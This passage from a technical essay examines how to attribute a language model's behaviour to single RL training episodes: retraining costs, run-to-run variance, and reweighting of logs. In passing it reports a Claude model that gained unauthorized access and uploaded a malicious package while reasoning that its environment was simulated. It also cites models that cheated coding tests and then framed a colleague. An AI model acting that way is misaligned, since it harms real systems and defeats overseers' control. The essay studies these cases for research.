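The last column uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes Shapley and Banzhaf methods, which treat training as a cooperative game and average an example's contribution over different subsets of the data. The Shapley value averages the change an example makes when it joins the dataset, over every order in which the examples could join. The shares always add up to the effect of removing all the examples, so redundant episodes no longer appear worthless.

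But the averaging also discards information that someone deciding whether to delete A needs. A and B receive the same share in both rows, although removing A would do nothing in one case and remove the whole effect in the other.

Shapley values are also hard to apply to reinforcement learning. A batch of 64 answers has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ subsets, and each would need many runs with fresh rollouts. Practical versions sample a few subsets, but many of those leave out most of the batch and produce updates unlike any in real training. Across rounds, the subsets are not well defined, because later episodes depend on earlier ones.

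Removing a whole group is simpler and deals with redundancy inside the group. The result depends on which answers the group includes. If the engineer overlooks a third goblin answer that would have been enough by itself, removing A and B still appears to have no effect. The policy may also write new goblin answers later, and only a rule applied in every round would remove those.

Redundancy also casts doubt on an assumption behind much of this research, that a model's behaviour traces back to a specific and implicitly small set of training examples. *LMD3* (2024) calls this the "data attribution hypothesis". If 500 rewarded goblin answers each nudged the policy a little, and any 400 of them would have been enough to produce the behaviour, no small set of examples explains it.

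### Which practical questions the total effect answers

The total effect is close to what an engineer needs to decide whether an episode should have been filtered out. A filter has to be applied before the later rollouts exist, so the right quantity is the average over what might follow, not the outcome for one particular model. The engineer should also measure what else the episode did, since the model might lose a useful skill without it. But real filters apply rules to many episodes. The engineer should test the rule itself, because a filter against goblin answers could be worthwhile even if each goblin answer had a total effect of zero.

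An episode's total effect can be misleading when the question is where the model learned a behaviour. The effect may be large for an early joke that only made later episodes of the behaviour more likely, and small for each of the hundreds of redundant answers that taught it. Measuring the behaviour at saved checkpoints would show when it spread, and removing groups of episodes from those rounds would better show which episodes taught it.

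Repeated runs give a range of effects, and in the example that range is too wide to tell whether this episode caused this model's habit.

The total effect belongs to one episode at one point in training, so a large effect doesn't necessarily mean the model should see more episodes like it. Rege attaches the effect to an occurrence because the same content can have a different effect when the learner is in a different state. For example, a first success at a task might have a large total effect in round 3, while a copy of it in round 300 would teach almost nothing to a policy that already succeeds. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that, in the earlier stage when models learn to predict text, the most influential past examples are not necessarily the best ones to show next.

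## How many retraining runs it takes to detect one episode's effect

The total effect is a difference between two averages over training runs, so estimating it takes many runs. Suppose the original model mentions goblins in 12% of its answers, and a model retrained without the early goblin answer does so in 7%. Deleting the answer could have caused the five-point gap, but two runs that both kept the answer might also have differed by that much.

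In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how much such runs differ by the end. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO and recorded how often it admitted failure after getting a puzzle wrong. The model was rewarded for solving the puzzle, not for admitting failure. In one test, they resumed training ten times from the same saved state at step 150, kept the puzzles in the same order, and changed only the random numbers used to sample answers. By step 300, the share of failures admitted ranged from 11% to 88% across the ten models.

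That was the widest spread in eight such tests. The median standard deviation was 0.10, so two runs from the same fork differ by about 11 percentage points on average. The engineer can therefore learn almost nothing from a five-point gap between two single runs.

### Where the chance comes from

A fork comparison removes some of the randomness in ordinary retraining. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find items on a screen, the seed for GRPO runs controls which 8,000 prompts the trainer picks, their order, and the sampling of rollouts. Runs from one fork share the prompts and their order, so only the sampling differs among these three. The environment adds more randomness if rollouts involve a simulated user, a tool with varying responses, or a language model as grader.

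Computer arithmetic is another source of variation between runs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that adding the same numbers in a different order produces different rounding errors. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change where the router sends it.

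Rounding differences alone can change the outcome of a training run. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the trainer split each batch, which leaves the update mathematically identical. Across six ways of splitting, the share of failures that the final model admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. When they repeated a run with the same split, the results matched bit for bit all five times. An experimenter can therefore remove this noise by fixing the hardware and software, but dropping an episode may change the batch's shape and therefore the rounding for every other episode.

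Fixing the seed can leave most of the variance in place. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined three independent batches of starting rollouts with eight training seeds in each of three settings. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the choice of starting rollouts and from a residual that neither the rollouts nor the seed explained.

### How much runs differ

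Runs often agree closely when the outcome measure is the score that training rewards. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs on mathematics averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 1 point for a 35-billion-parameter agent trained three times from the same starting model. The three GRPO runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) are an exception, with standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points on three measures of performance.

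Behaviours that the reward doesn't determine can vary much more between runs. In 20 full retrainings by Feng and colleagues, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The final frequency of a neutral phrase they tested, "Thanks for the question," ranged from 0 to 90% when nothing in the prompt determined its use. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs.

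Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found similar variation in harmful behaviour between seeds. They trained models on coding tasks whose tests the models could cheat, then measured how often each model would frame a colleague. Two seeds of the same setup gave 65% and 39%, and two seeds of a related setup gave 44% and 71%.

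An engineer tracing an unwanted habit is often dealing with a behaviour of this sort, so the stability of benchmark scores is little comfort.

The results can also fall into two clusters. In the hardest setting of *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, about 40% of runs ended near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, although there were only ten seeds. The average of such runs is about 0.52, far from both clusters, and their standard deviation is about 0.35. Deleting an episode might then affect the results mainly by changing how likely a run is to end in the upper cluster.

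### A deletion experiment with a planted habit

Nautiyal's experiment with the nonsense word "QZXBT" shows that a deletion test with few runs is hard to interpret. Nautiyal first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 200 steps on ten examples that linked "QZXBT" to the prompt word "frobnitz", then for 1,000 steps with GRPO on 16 rollouts per step. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts received a bonus reward of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". The outcome was the share of 20 test prompts containing "frobnitz" to which the final model responded with "QZXBT".

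Three runs with identical settings but different seeds ended at 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70, a standard deviation of 0.30.

The deletion test described above used an earlier, closely matched setup in which bonuses were available throughout GRPO training. Removing the bonus rollouts lowered the rate by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, an average of 0.27. Removing the same number of random rollouts changed it by 0.000 on every seed.

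All three pairs show a drop, but three pairs is a small sample. A standard t-interval for the average drop runs from 0.01 to 0.53. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, uses a test with weaker assumptions, which calculates how often a total at least as large would appear if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Three pairs allow only eight combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. Getting below 0.05 would take at least six pairs.

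Nautiyal does not say whether the later rollouts were sampled again after the deletion, so the drop of 0.27 could be a total effect or a fixed-data effect. The main study's logs stored only hashes of the rollouts. If the earlier runs used the same kind of log, nobody could have replayed their text, which would suggest a total effect. But runs differed so much in the main study that three exact zeros would be surprising if each pair of runs had sampled its later rollouts independently. The habit may have been so strong that every test prompt triggered it with or without the random deletions, which would explain the zeros. Consistent with this, the run that kept everything on the first seed was at about 1.00.

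The runs in the deletion test also predate the checks that later caught a wrongly resumed run, so no audit can confirm that they started fresh and produced the full number of rollouts. The experiment is good evidence that the bonus rollouts strengthened the habit, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The number of runs per arm

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the outcome between runs and $\Delta$ the effect to be detected. Call the runs that keep the episode one arm of the experiment and the runs without it the other. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm is

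$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $\Delta$. Because the number of runs scales with $1/\Delta^2$, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

The book-length guide *What Broke & Why* applies this formula to reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, it takes 16 runs per arm to detect a gain of five percentage points and 99 to detect a gain of two. It also warns against using the wrong standard deviation. The formula shouldn't use the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run or the variation between test prompts. For a total effect, $\sigma$ should come from repeated continuations of the same fork.

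| Standard deviation between runs | Effect of 0.30 | Effect of 0.10 | Effect of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | a few | a few | 16 |
| 0.05 | a few | 4 | 393 |
| 0.10 | a few | 16 | 1,570 |
| 0.30 | 16 | 142 | about 14,100 |

The formula is slightly too optimistic when it gives a small number, because the experimenter also has to estimate $\sigma$ from those few runs.

The bottom row uses the standard deviation across Nautiyal's three seeds, 0.30, which is a rough estimate. If results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be as low as 0.16, and the highest possible for a rate is 0.50. The number of runs needed, estimated at 14,100, could therefore be anywhere from about 3,800 to 39,000. Forked runs might also vary less than full retraining runs, since they share a history and an order of prompts.

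A typical episode's effect may be far smaller than 0.01. In Nautiyal's main setup, about 1,500 rollouts per run earned the bonus. If the drop of 0.27 were divided equally among them, each would account for 0.00018, and detecting the effect of one would take about 45 million runs per arm. This is only an illustration, since the effects of single episodes need not add up to the total, but it shows how many more runs it takes to detect one episode's effect than the effect of the whole class.

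Testing each model on more prompts takes little compute, but the benefit is limited. With 20 prompts and a true rate of 0.70, measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.10, so its variance is about a ninth of the variance between Nautiyal's seeds. Using thousands of prompts would therefore reduce the number of training runs needed by only about a tenth. *Probe with Participation Trophies* likewise notes that 200 evaluation questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds.

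A yes-or-no outcome can also require many runs. In the earlier example, the goblin habit emerged in 70% of runs with the episode and 40% of runs without it. Detecting that difference would take about 40 runs per arm.

### What correlated pairs save

Coupling the two runs, so that each pair shares random numbers, can reduce the noise in their difference. If the two outcomes in a pair have correlation $\rho$, the number of pairs becomes

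$$n_{\text{pairs}} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 14,100 runs per arm to about 1,410, and one of 0.99 would reduce them to 141. With no correlation, the experimenter saves no runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) makes the same point with an economic simulation.

Pairing can work very well in language-model training. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with VEPO using the same three seeds. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each method's accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about half a point, but VEPO's advantage on the three seeds was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.98, enough to reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of 19. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the factor is about five. Both estimates are very rough because each rests on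 only three pairs.

Sharing a seed may save far fewer runs when the experimenter deletes an episode. Some of the correlation between runs with the same seed probably comes from seeing the same prompts in the same order, and runs from one fork already share that order. The saving also depends on the outcome measured. VEPO and GRPO were compared on accuracy. Feng and colleagues measured failure admission, and their six runs that shared a seed and differed only in rounding varied about as much as their 20 runs with different seeds. Sharing random numbers therefore seems to have produced little or no correlation in that behaviour, and deleting an episode usually disturbs training more than rounding does.

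Coupling should help most when the fork is close to the end of training, because the two runs then have little time to diverge. The experimenter can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot set of pairs before deciding how many more to run.

### The cost of testing every episode

Consider a training run with 500 rounds of 512 episodes, or 256,000 episodes in all. An alternative run costs almost as much as a full run if the fork is in round 1 and almost nothing if it is in round 499. On average it costs half a run. Rerunning training once for every episode would therefore cost

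$$512 \times 500 \times \tfrac12 = 128{,}000$$

full runs.

The baselines take far less compute, because all 512 episodes in a round have the same fork and can share baseline runs. Running one baseline continuation for each of the 500 rounds takes about as much compute as 250 full runs.

Sharing the baseline also changes how best to divide the compute. If the effect is as large as the standard deviation, 16 runs per arm are enough for one episode. To test all 512 episodes in a round, the experimenter can instead run the baseline about 185 times and each alternative just over eight times. This keeps each comparison as precise but cuts the total number of runs by almost half. Testing every episode in all 500 rounds would still take about a million full runs. For effects of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the total would be close to a billion.

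Testing so many episodes also creates false alarms. At the 5% level, about 12,800 of the 256,000 would appear to matter even if none did. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but each episode then needs almost five times as many runs.

The compute needed to delete each episode in turn and retrain grows with the square of the length of training. If the number of rounds doubles, there are twice as many episodes to delete and each rerun is twice as long. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues noted this quadratic growth in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) for agents that keep their past experience in a buffer and repeatedly learn from it. The buffer grows by one experience per training step, so a run of $I$ steps requires about $I^2$ steps of retraining. $I$ typically ranges from a thousand to a million.

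Hiraoka and colleagues estimated that leave-one-out retraining for Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, would take more than 462 days, compared with about a day and a half for their own method, which needs no retraining. The estimate assumes roughly 300 retrainings, one for each 5,000-step stage of the run. At the same speed, retraining once for each of the run's 1.5 million experiences would take thousands of years. Their version of leave-one-out keeps the rest of the buffer fixed, so it would measure a fixed-data effect.

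A single suspect episode can still be tested. For one goblin answer in round 3, using 16 runs per arm would take about 32 full runs. A small research model could be trained that many times, but the test would detect only a large effect.

### Cheaper experiments

Deleting a group of episodes is the most direct way to get a larger effect. If 30 episodes each have an effect of −0.01 and the effects add up, deleting all of them changes the outcome by −0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the number of runs needed per arm falls from about 14,100 to 16. The reduction is much smaller if some episodes strengthen the habit and others weaken it, because their effects partly cancel.

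The result applies only to the group of 30 as a whole. To find out which half matters more, the experimenter would need to detect an effect of about −0.15, which takes 63 runs per arm. Each further halving quadruples the number of runs.

Retraining without a group of examples is already practical when the dataset is fixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used signals inside the model to flag the responsible training examples, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. But the model was learning from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so deleting examples could not change any later rollouts.

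The experimenter can also choose a late fork, since an alternative run from round 450 takes a tenth of the compute of a full run. If the trainer saved its state only every 50 rounds, the experimenter can start from the last checkpoint before the episode and repeat the updates on the saved rollouts until reaching the fork. This needs no new sampling, but reproducing the original state exactly requires the same hardware and software settings.

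Stopping early saves compute for early episodes as well. Following both arms for 20 rounds instead of 500 takes 4% as much compute, and the runs have less time to drift apart by chance. But this measures the effect after 20 rounds, which may later fade, grow or change sign. It would miss the benefits of a rare success if they take 100 rounds to appear.

Small models are easier to retrain many times, but the effect and the noise may each be different in a large one. When Feng and colleagues moved from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, failure admission remained highly variable and the share of puzzles solved became more variable.

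Penalizing drift from the starting policy on failed but well-formed answers also reduced the noise. The penalty made failure admission much more consistent across 20 matched pairs of runs, though it lowered the small model's success on the task. An experimenter who added such a penalty would need fewer runs, but would be measuring the episode's effect in a different training process.

### Controls

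Before deleting anything, the experimenter should restore the fork twice with the same random numbers and check that the two runs are identical. If they differ, some part of the training state is missing or the hardware is adding noise. The experimenter should then restore the fork many times with different random numbers, still deleting nothing, as Feng and colleagues did. These runs provide the standard deviation for the sample-size formula and serve as the baseline arm.

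Repeating a training run even once with a different seed can be useful. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model and found a 7.7-point range in accuracy, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that it tested. This control required one additional training run, and the paper recommends doing it before the other comparisons.

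Deleting random episodes tests whether removing any episodes would have the same effect as removing the suspects. The random episodes have to be comparable to the suspects, because deleting an answer from a GRPO group whose answers all earn the same reward usually changes nothing. Nautiyal's bonus rollouts often created differences in reward within their groups, while many of the randomly chosen rollouts may have come from groups with no such differences. A stricter control would delete random episodes that come from the same rounds as the suspects and have advantages of similar size.

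The experimenter can also test the deletion code on a group whose answers all received the same reward. If the trainer has no KL penalty and still divides by the original batch size, masking one of these answers should leave the update unchanged.

### When developers retrain to explain a behaviour

AI companies sometimes face a version of this problem with full-scale models. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly reasoning that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic looked for causes of this biased reasoning in the model's training.

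Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's reinforcement learning included tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other version's training left these tasks out and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. The version trained without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the run-to-run variance Anthropic had seen before. Employees found this version more usable, and the company released it.

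According to the sample-size formula, one run per arm gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about four times the standard deviation between runs. A result within the usual variance therefore could not show that leaving out the tasks was harmless. The comparison also could not isolate the tasks' effect, because the rewards had changed too.

Anthropic later ran something closer to a fork experiment. It returned to a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and continued training with a larger and more varied set of alignment tasks. Biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower being better, averaged 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the new version. The company concluded that removing the original tasks had been a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, but it did not find a single root cause.

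This comparison included fresh rollouts, because each version continued to learn from its own attempts. But it compared only two trained models, and testing each on many simulated scenarios does not show how much the result would vary if Anthropic repeated the training. The experiment also added new tasks instead of removing the original ones, so it gives only indirect evidence about what the removal did.

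Golechha and colleagues came closer to removing only the suspected cause. Their control runs used the same reinforcement learning but disabled the ways of cheating the coding tests. One control also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made it less clear how much of the behaviour in one of the most misaligned models came from cheating. If they had compared that model only with the model before training, they would have missed this drift and attributed all the change to cheating.

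OpenAI did not report such a rerun in its account of the goblin habit. It found the reward signal responsible by comparing logged outputs and their scores, which took a tiny fraction of the compute that retraining would.

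## What the logs of one run can and cannot reveal about the total effect

Measuring one episode's total effect by retraining can take thousands of runs, so computing it from the original run's logs would be useful. Saved rollouts are enough to compute the fixed-data effect. *D'BEAST* (2026), which traces a driving agent's decisions to bad experiences in its training log, replays the log exactly except for removing one update, or only the penalty for one event. The total effect also depends on how the later data would have changed. Whether the logs can show this depends on how the learner influences that data.

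### Identical logs, different total effects

Rege proves that logs are not enough, in general, to determine the total effect. This holds even for a record far better than any real log, one that contains the probability of every possible continuation of the baseline run and the outcome of training on each continuation at every weight $w$ of the episode. Two training processes can have the same such record and still have different total effects.

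The example in the proof has two rounds. The learner's state is a single number $\theta$, which starts at 0. The first interaction is always the same, and learning from it with weight $w$ sets $\theta$ to $w-1$, so $\theta$ is 0 in the baseline run and −1 if the first update is deleted. The second interaction, which we can think of as a rater's score, is 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\gamma$ is how strongly the rater reacts to the learner. The learner then sets $\theta$ to the score, and this final value is the outcome measure.

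In the baseline run, $\theta$ is 0, so the score is 1 with probability $1/2$ for any $\gamma$. The fixed-data effect is always zero, because a learner that receives a saved score ends at that score with or without the first update. But when the score is freshly sampled, deleting the first update changes the probability of a score of 1 from $1/2$ to $\sigma(-\gamma)$.

| Rater's reaction $\gamma$ | Chance of a 1 in the baseline run | Fixed-data effect | Total effect of deletion |
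|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.38 |

The slope of the expected outcome at $w=1$ is $\gamma/4$, which can take any value without changing the record. Repeating the baseline run wouldn't help, because no baseline run shows how the rater would treat a learner with $\theta=-1$. Rege uses the same construction to show that even an engineer who knows the learner's code, exact update rule and action probabilities cannot work out the effect if prompts or rewards react to the learner in an unknown way.

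The logs of a baseline run cannot show whether a rater reacts to the learner or to the answers seen so far. The learner passes through many states during training, but each state follows from the history before it. An experimenter could test this by giving the rater an altered learner at the same point in the history, but that requires new data.

### When an engineer can reweight old rollouts

The logs can be enough if the learner influences later data only through its own actions, with known probabilities. Rege calls this the action-only class. In each round, the environment supplies a context $x$ (such as a prompt), the learner takes an action $a$ (such as an answer), and the environment returns a reward $r$. The interaction law must have the form

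$$K_s^\theta(x,a,r\mid z)=D_s(x\mid z)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;P_s(r\mid x,a,z),$$

where $z$ is the history so far. The context law $D_s$ and the reward law $P_s$ may depend on this history, but not on the learner's state $\theta$.

Take a continuation $c$ of the baseline run and train two learners on it, one with the episode and one without. Let $\theta_s$ and $\theta'_s$ be their states at the start of round $s$. The probabilities that the baseline run and the alternative run would collect $c$ are

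$$Q_1(c)=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} D_s\,\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s\mid x_s)\,P_s,\qquad Q_0(c)=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} D_s\,\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s\mid x_s)\,P_s.$$

$D_s$ and $P_s$ have the same values in both products because the recorded history is the same. They cancel when we divide:

$$\Lambda(c)=\frac{Q_0(c)}{Q_1(c)}=\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}.$$

The expected outcome of the alternative run is therefore a weighted average over continuations of the baseline run:

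$$\Psi(0;h)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}\big[\Lambda(c)\,F_0(c)\big].$$

This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Because the environment terms cancel, the engineer doesn't need to know how a search tool or simulated user produces its responses, as long as it responds only to the text.

The formula gives the right answer in the bandit where the fixed-data effect had the wrong sign. The learner pulls arm 1 with probability 1/2 after the first update and 1/4 without it. A logged pull of arm 1 therefore gets weight $0.25/0.5=0.5$, and a pull of arm 0 gets $0.75/0.5=1.5$. Applying these weights to the final probabilities of the learner without the update gives

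$$0.500\times0.5\times0.993+0.475\times1.5\times0.043+0.025\times1.5\times0.250\approx0.288,$$

the same value as when the altered learner makes its own pulls.

The formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that anything the alternative run could collect must have some chance of occurring in the baseline run. If the baseline learner never pulled arm 0, no weight could make up for the missing data. The engineer must also know the update rule and be able to compute the outcome measure for the altered final policy.

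Reweighting still involves training the altered learner on the saved rollouts, but this is much faster than sampling new ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, measured 320 seconds to sample a batch and 36 seconds to compute the gradient. At those speeds, retraining on saved rollouts takes about a tenth as long as retraining with fresh ones.

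### Which language-model runs meet the condition

Training on mathematics problems with a fixed answer checker fits the action-only class well. In the set-up Zhu and colleagues describe, the prompts come from a fixed collection, each new token is added to the text, and a deterministic check rewards a correct answer with 1 and any other answer with 0, so only the policy's token probabilities change when the learner changes.

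Human raters are harder to classify. A rater who loses patience after reading fifty goblin answers is reacting to the recorded history, which the formula allows. But a rater who also uses the latest model at home, and grades differently as a result, is reacting to the learner in a way the logs do not show. The same problem arises if an engineer tries a checkpoint, finds too many goblins and changes the reward rule.

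Many trainers choose prompts by pass rate, the share of a prompt's answers that are correct. The engineer knows this rule and can model it. If the trainer measures all pass rates once with the starting model, the choice doesn't depend on later learning. Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose answers all earn the same reward, so the sampled answers determine which prompts are kept. The formula works in this case as long as the log includes the discarded answers and their probabilities. If the log includes only the kept answers, the engineer also has to work out how likely each policy was to produce a group that passed the filter.

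Overlap can fail even when the selection rule is known. Zhu and colleagues' training method periodically scores every prompt using the current policy's gradients and keeps the top 10%. An engineer could compute which prompts it would have kept under the altered policy. But if any of these were not used at that stage of the baseline run, the logs contain no answers to them from that stage, and reweighting cannot supply any.

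The action probabilities may be less certain than they seem, because one program usually samples the rollouts and another computes the updates. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities even with identical model weights. The average difference was small, but for some tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1.0, enough to change an importance weight by a factor of about 2.7.

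*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists other ways in which a log can misrepresent the sampling. If the sampler uses top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, the probability it reports may not be the one it used to draw the token. Top-p sampling can also violate overlap, since the altered policy might choose a token that the baseline sampler excluded. If the log stores only text, converting it back into tokens can produce a different sequence. A usable log therefore needs the original tokens and the probabilities the sampler used to draw them.

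### Why the weights become useless in a long run

Even when all the conditions hold, the weight $\Lambda$ has one factor for every token sampled after the fork, and small differences build up. Suppose the two learners' log-probabilities differ by a random amount for each token, independently and with standard deviation $s$. After $N$ tokens, $\log\Lambda$ is roughly normal with variance $Ns^2$. The weights must average 1, so the mean of $\log\Lambda$ is $-Ns^2/2$, and the effective share of the sample is

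$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\Lambda^2]}=e^{-Ns^2}.$$

A share of 37% means that 100 weighted continuations provide about as much information as 37 equally weighted ones. A standard deviation of 0.001 means that a token's probability typically changes by 0.1%.

| Tokens after the fork | Effective share, $s=0.001$ | Effective share, $s=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 90% |
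| 100 million | practically zero | 37% |
| 1 billion | practically zero | 0.005% |

With 500 rounds of 512 episodes and 500 tokens per answer, the run in the previous section would sample 128 million tokens. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate estimates generally require a number of samples close to the exponential of the KL divergence between the target distribution and the sampling distribution. With $s=0.001$, the divergence here is $Ns^2/2=64$, so the engineer would need about $6\times10^{27}$ continuations.

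The value of 0.001 is an illustration, and the real difference after deleting one episode could be smaller. Both learners in the formula train on the same rollouts, so the ratio omits the differences that would build up if each sampled its own. Numerical errors alone can reach 0.001. Li and colleagues found a discrepancy between sampler and trainer of about 0.02 per token when the sampler used 8-bit numbers, and below 0.001 with 16-bit numbers. If an engineer took one probability in each ratio from the sampler and the other from the trainer, and the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effective share would fall to 37% after 2,500 tokens.

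The calculation may also be optimistic because it assumes that differences are independent and normal. A policy that has become less likely to mention goblins will give lower probabilities to many related tokens, so the differences add up instead of partly cancelling. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that consistent differences make a weight grow or shrink exponentially with length. In its preliminary experiments, weights often became too large for stable calculation in 32-bit arithmetic. Storing their logarithms would avoid the overflow but not the loss of effective samples.

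Extreme ratios on a few tokens reduce the effective share further. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on answers sampled from its starting weights and measured how quickly the ratio for a single token spread out. Under a normal distribution, the effective share would have fallen below one half at step 14, but it did so at step 11.

Reinforcement learning researchers have long known about this problem. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a result that, under some assumptions, the variance of importance sampling grows at least exponentially with the number of actions. *VESPO* (2026) describes the same exponential growth within a single language-model answer.

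A common remedy is to weight each token by its own ratio instead of the product over the whole answer. Zhu and colleagues do this when they estimate the current policy's gradients from the starting model's answers. But as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a token's ratio corrects only the choice of that token given the text before it. It does not correct for the new policy's different chance of producing that earlier text.

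Zhu and colleagues checked their gradient estimates on 50 problems after 200 training steps. For 40 of the problems, the estimate pointed in broadly the same direction as a gradient computed from fresh rollouts (a cosine similarity above 0.6). However, when they used the gradients to pick the 10% of problems most similar to each problem, the estimated and fresh gradients agreed on only 28.8% of the picks. The estimates were good enough to speed up training by choosing useful prompts, but these results are weak support for using them to find the single episode behind a behaviour.

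Another remedy, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the ratios of the actions that came before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always reduce the variance. It cannot help with the total effect, because the outcome is measured on the final policy, after all the later actions, so their ratios all stay in the weight. Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. In the extreme case, where every weight is 1, the method gives the average fixed-data effect again. For small changes in an episode's weight, taking derivatives can turn the product of ratios into a sum, as in the RL-IF method of Liu and colleagues.

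### One run supplies one continuation

The reweighting formula is an average over many continuations from the same fork, but an ordinary training run supplies only one. In the bandit, the estimate from a single baseline run would be one of three numbers:

| Logged second pull | Probability | Weight | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, pays | 0.500 | 0.5 | −0.456 |
| Arm 0, pays | 0.475 | 1.5 | +0.017 |
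| Arm 0, does not pay | 0.025 | 1.5 | −0.125 |

These estimates average to the correct total effect of −0.223, but none of them is close to it, and almost half of all runs would give an estimate with the wrong sign. A run of 500 rounds contains 500 forks, but they have different histories and all their logged continuations end in the same final policy, so averaging over them would not remove the random variation specific to that run.

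The engineer can collect more continuations by repeating the baseline run from the fork. This requires new rollouts, but the same rollouts could be used to test every episode in the round. For each episode, the engineer would still have to train an altered learner on every continuation. If the weights did not collapse, testing a whole round this way could take as little as a tenth of the computing time needed to sample separately for each deletion, at the speeds that Zhu and colleagues measured.

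### Letting the rollouts respond for a limited number of rounds

The version of the effect in which the altered policy shapes the data for only $L$ rounds, which Rege calls the depth-$L$ target, is a compromise between the fixed-data effect and the total effect. Under this rule, a continuation $c$ has probability

$$Q^{L}_0(c)=\prod_{s=t+1}^{t+L}K_s^{\theta'_s}(z_s\mid z_{1:s-1})\prod_{s=t+L+1}^{T}K_s^{\theta_s}(z_s\mid z_{1:s-1}).$$

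Setting $L=0$ gives the average fixed-data effect, and setting $L=T-t$ gives the total effect.

In the action-only class, truncation makes the weights more manageable. After round $t+L$, the numerator and denominator of each ratio are equal, so the weight includes only the tokens from the first $L$ rounds. With 512 answers of 500 tokens per round and $s=0.001$, the effective share is 77% for $L=1$, 36% for $L=4$ and 8% for $L=10$, regardless of how long training continues.

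The cost is that the target leaves out the later rounds' contributions $\Xi_s$ to the data-shift term. If $\Psi_L(w;h)$ is the expected outcome under the depth-$L$ rule, the omitted part of the slope is exactly

$$\left.\frac{d\Psi}{dw}\right|_{w=1}-\left.\frac{d\Psi_L}{dw}\right|_{w=1}=\sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\Xi_s].$$

Computing this sum exactly would be as hard as computing the effect itself, so Rege proposes using the three-factor bound introduced earlier. The engineer sets a tolerance and chooses the smallest $L$ for which the bound's terms for the omitted rounds sum to at most that tolerance.

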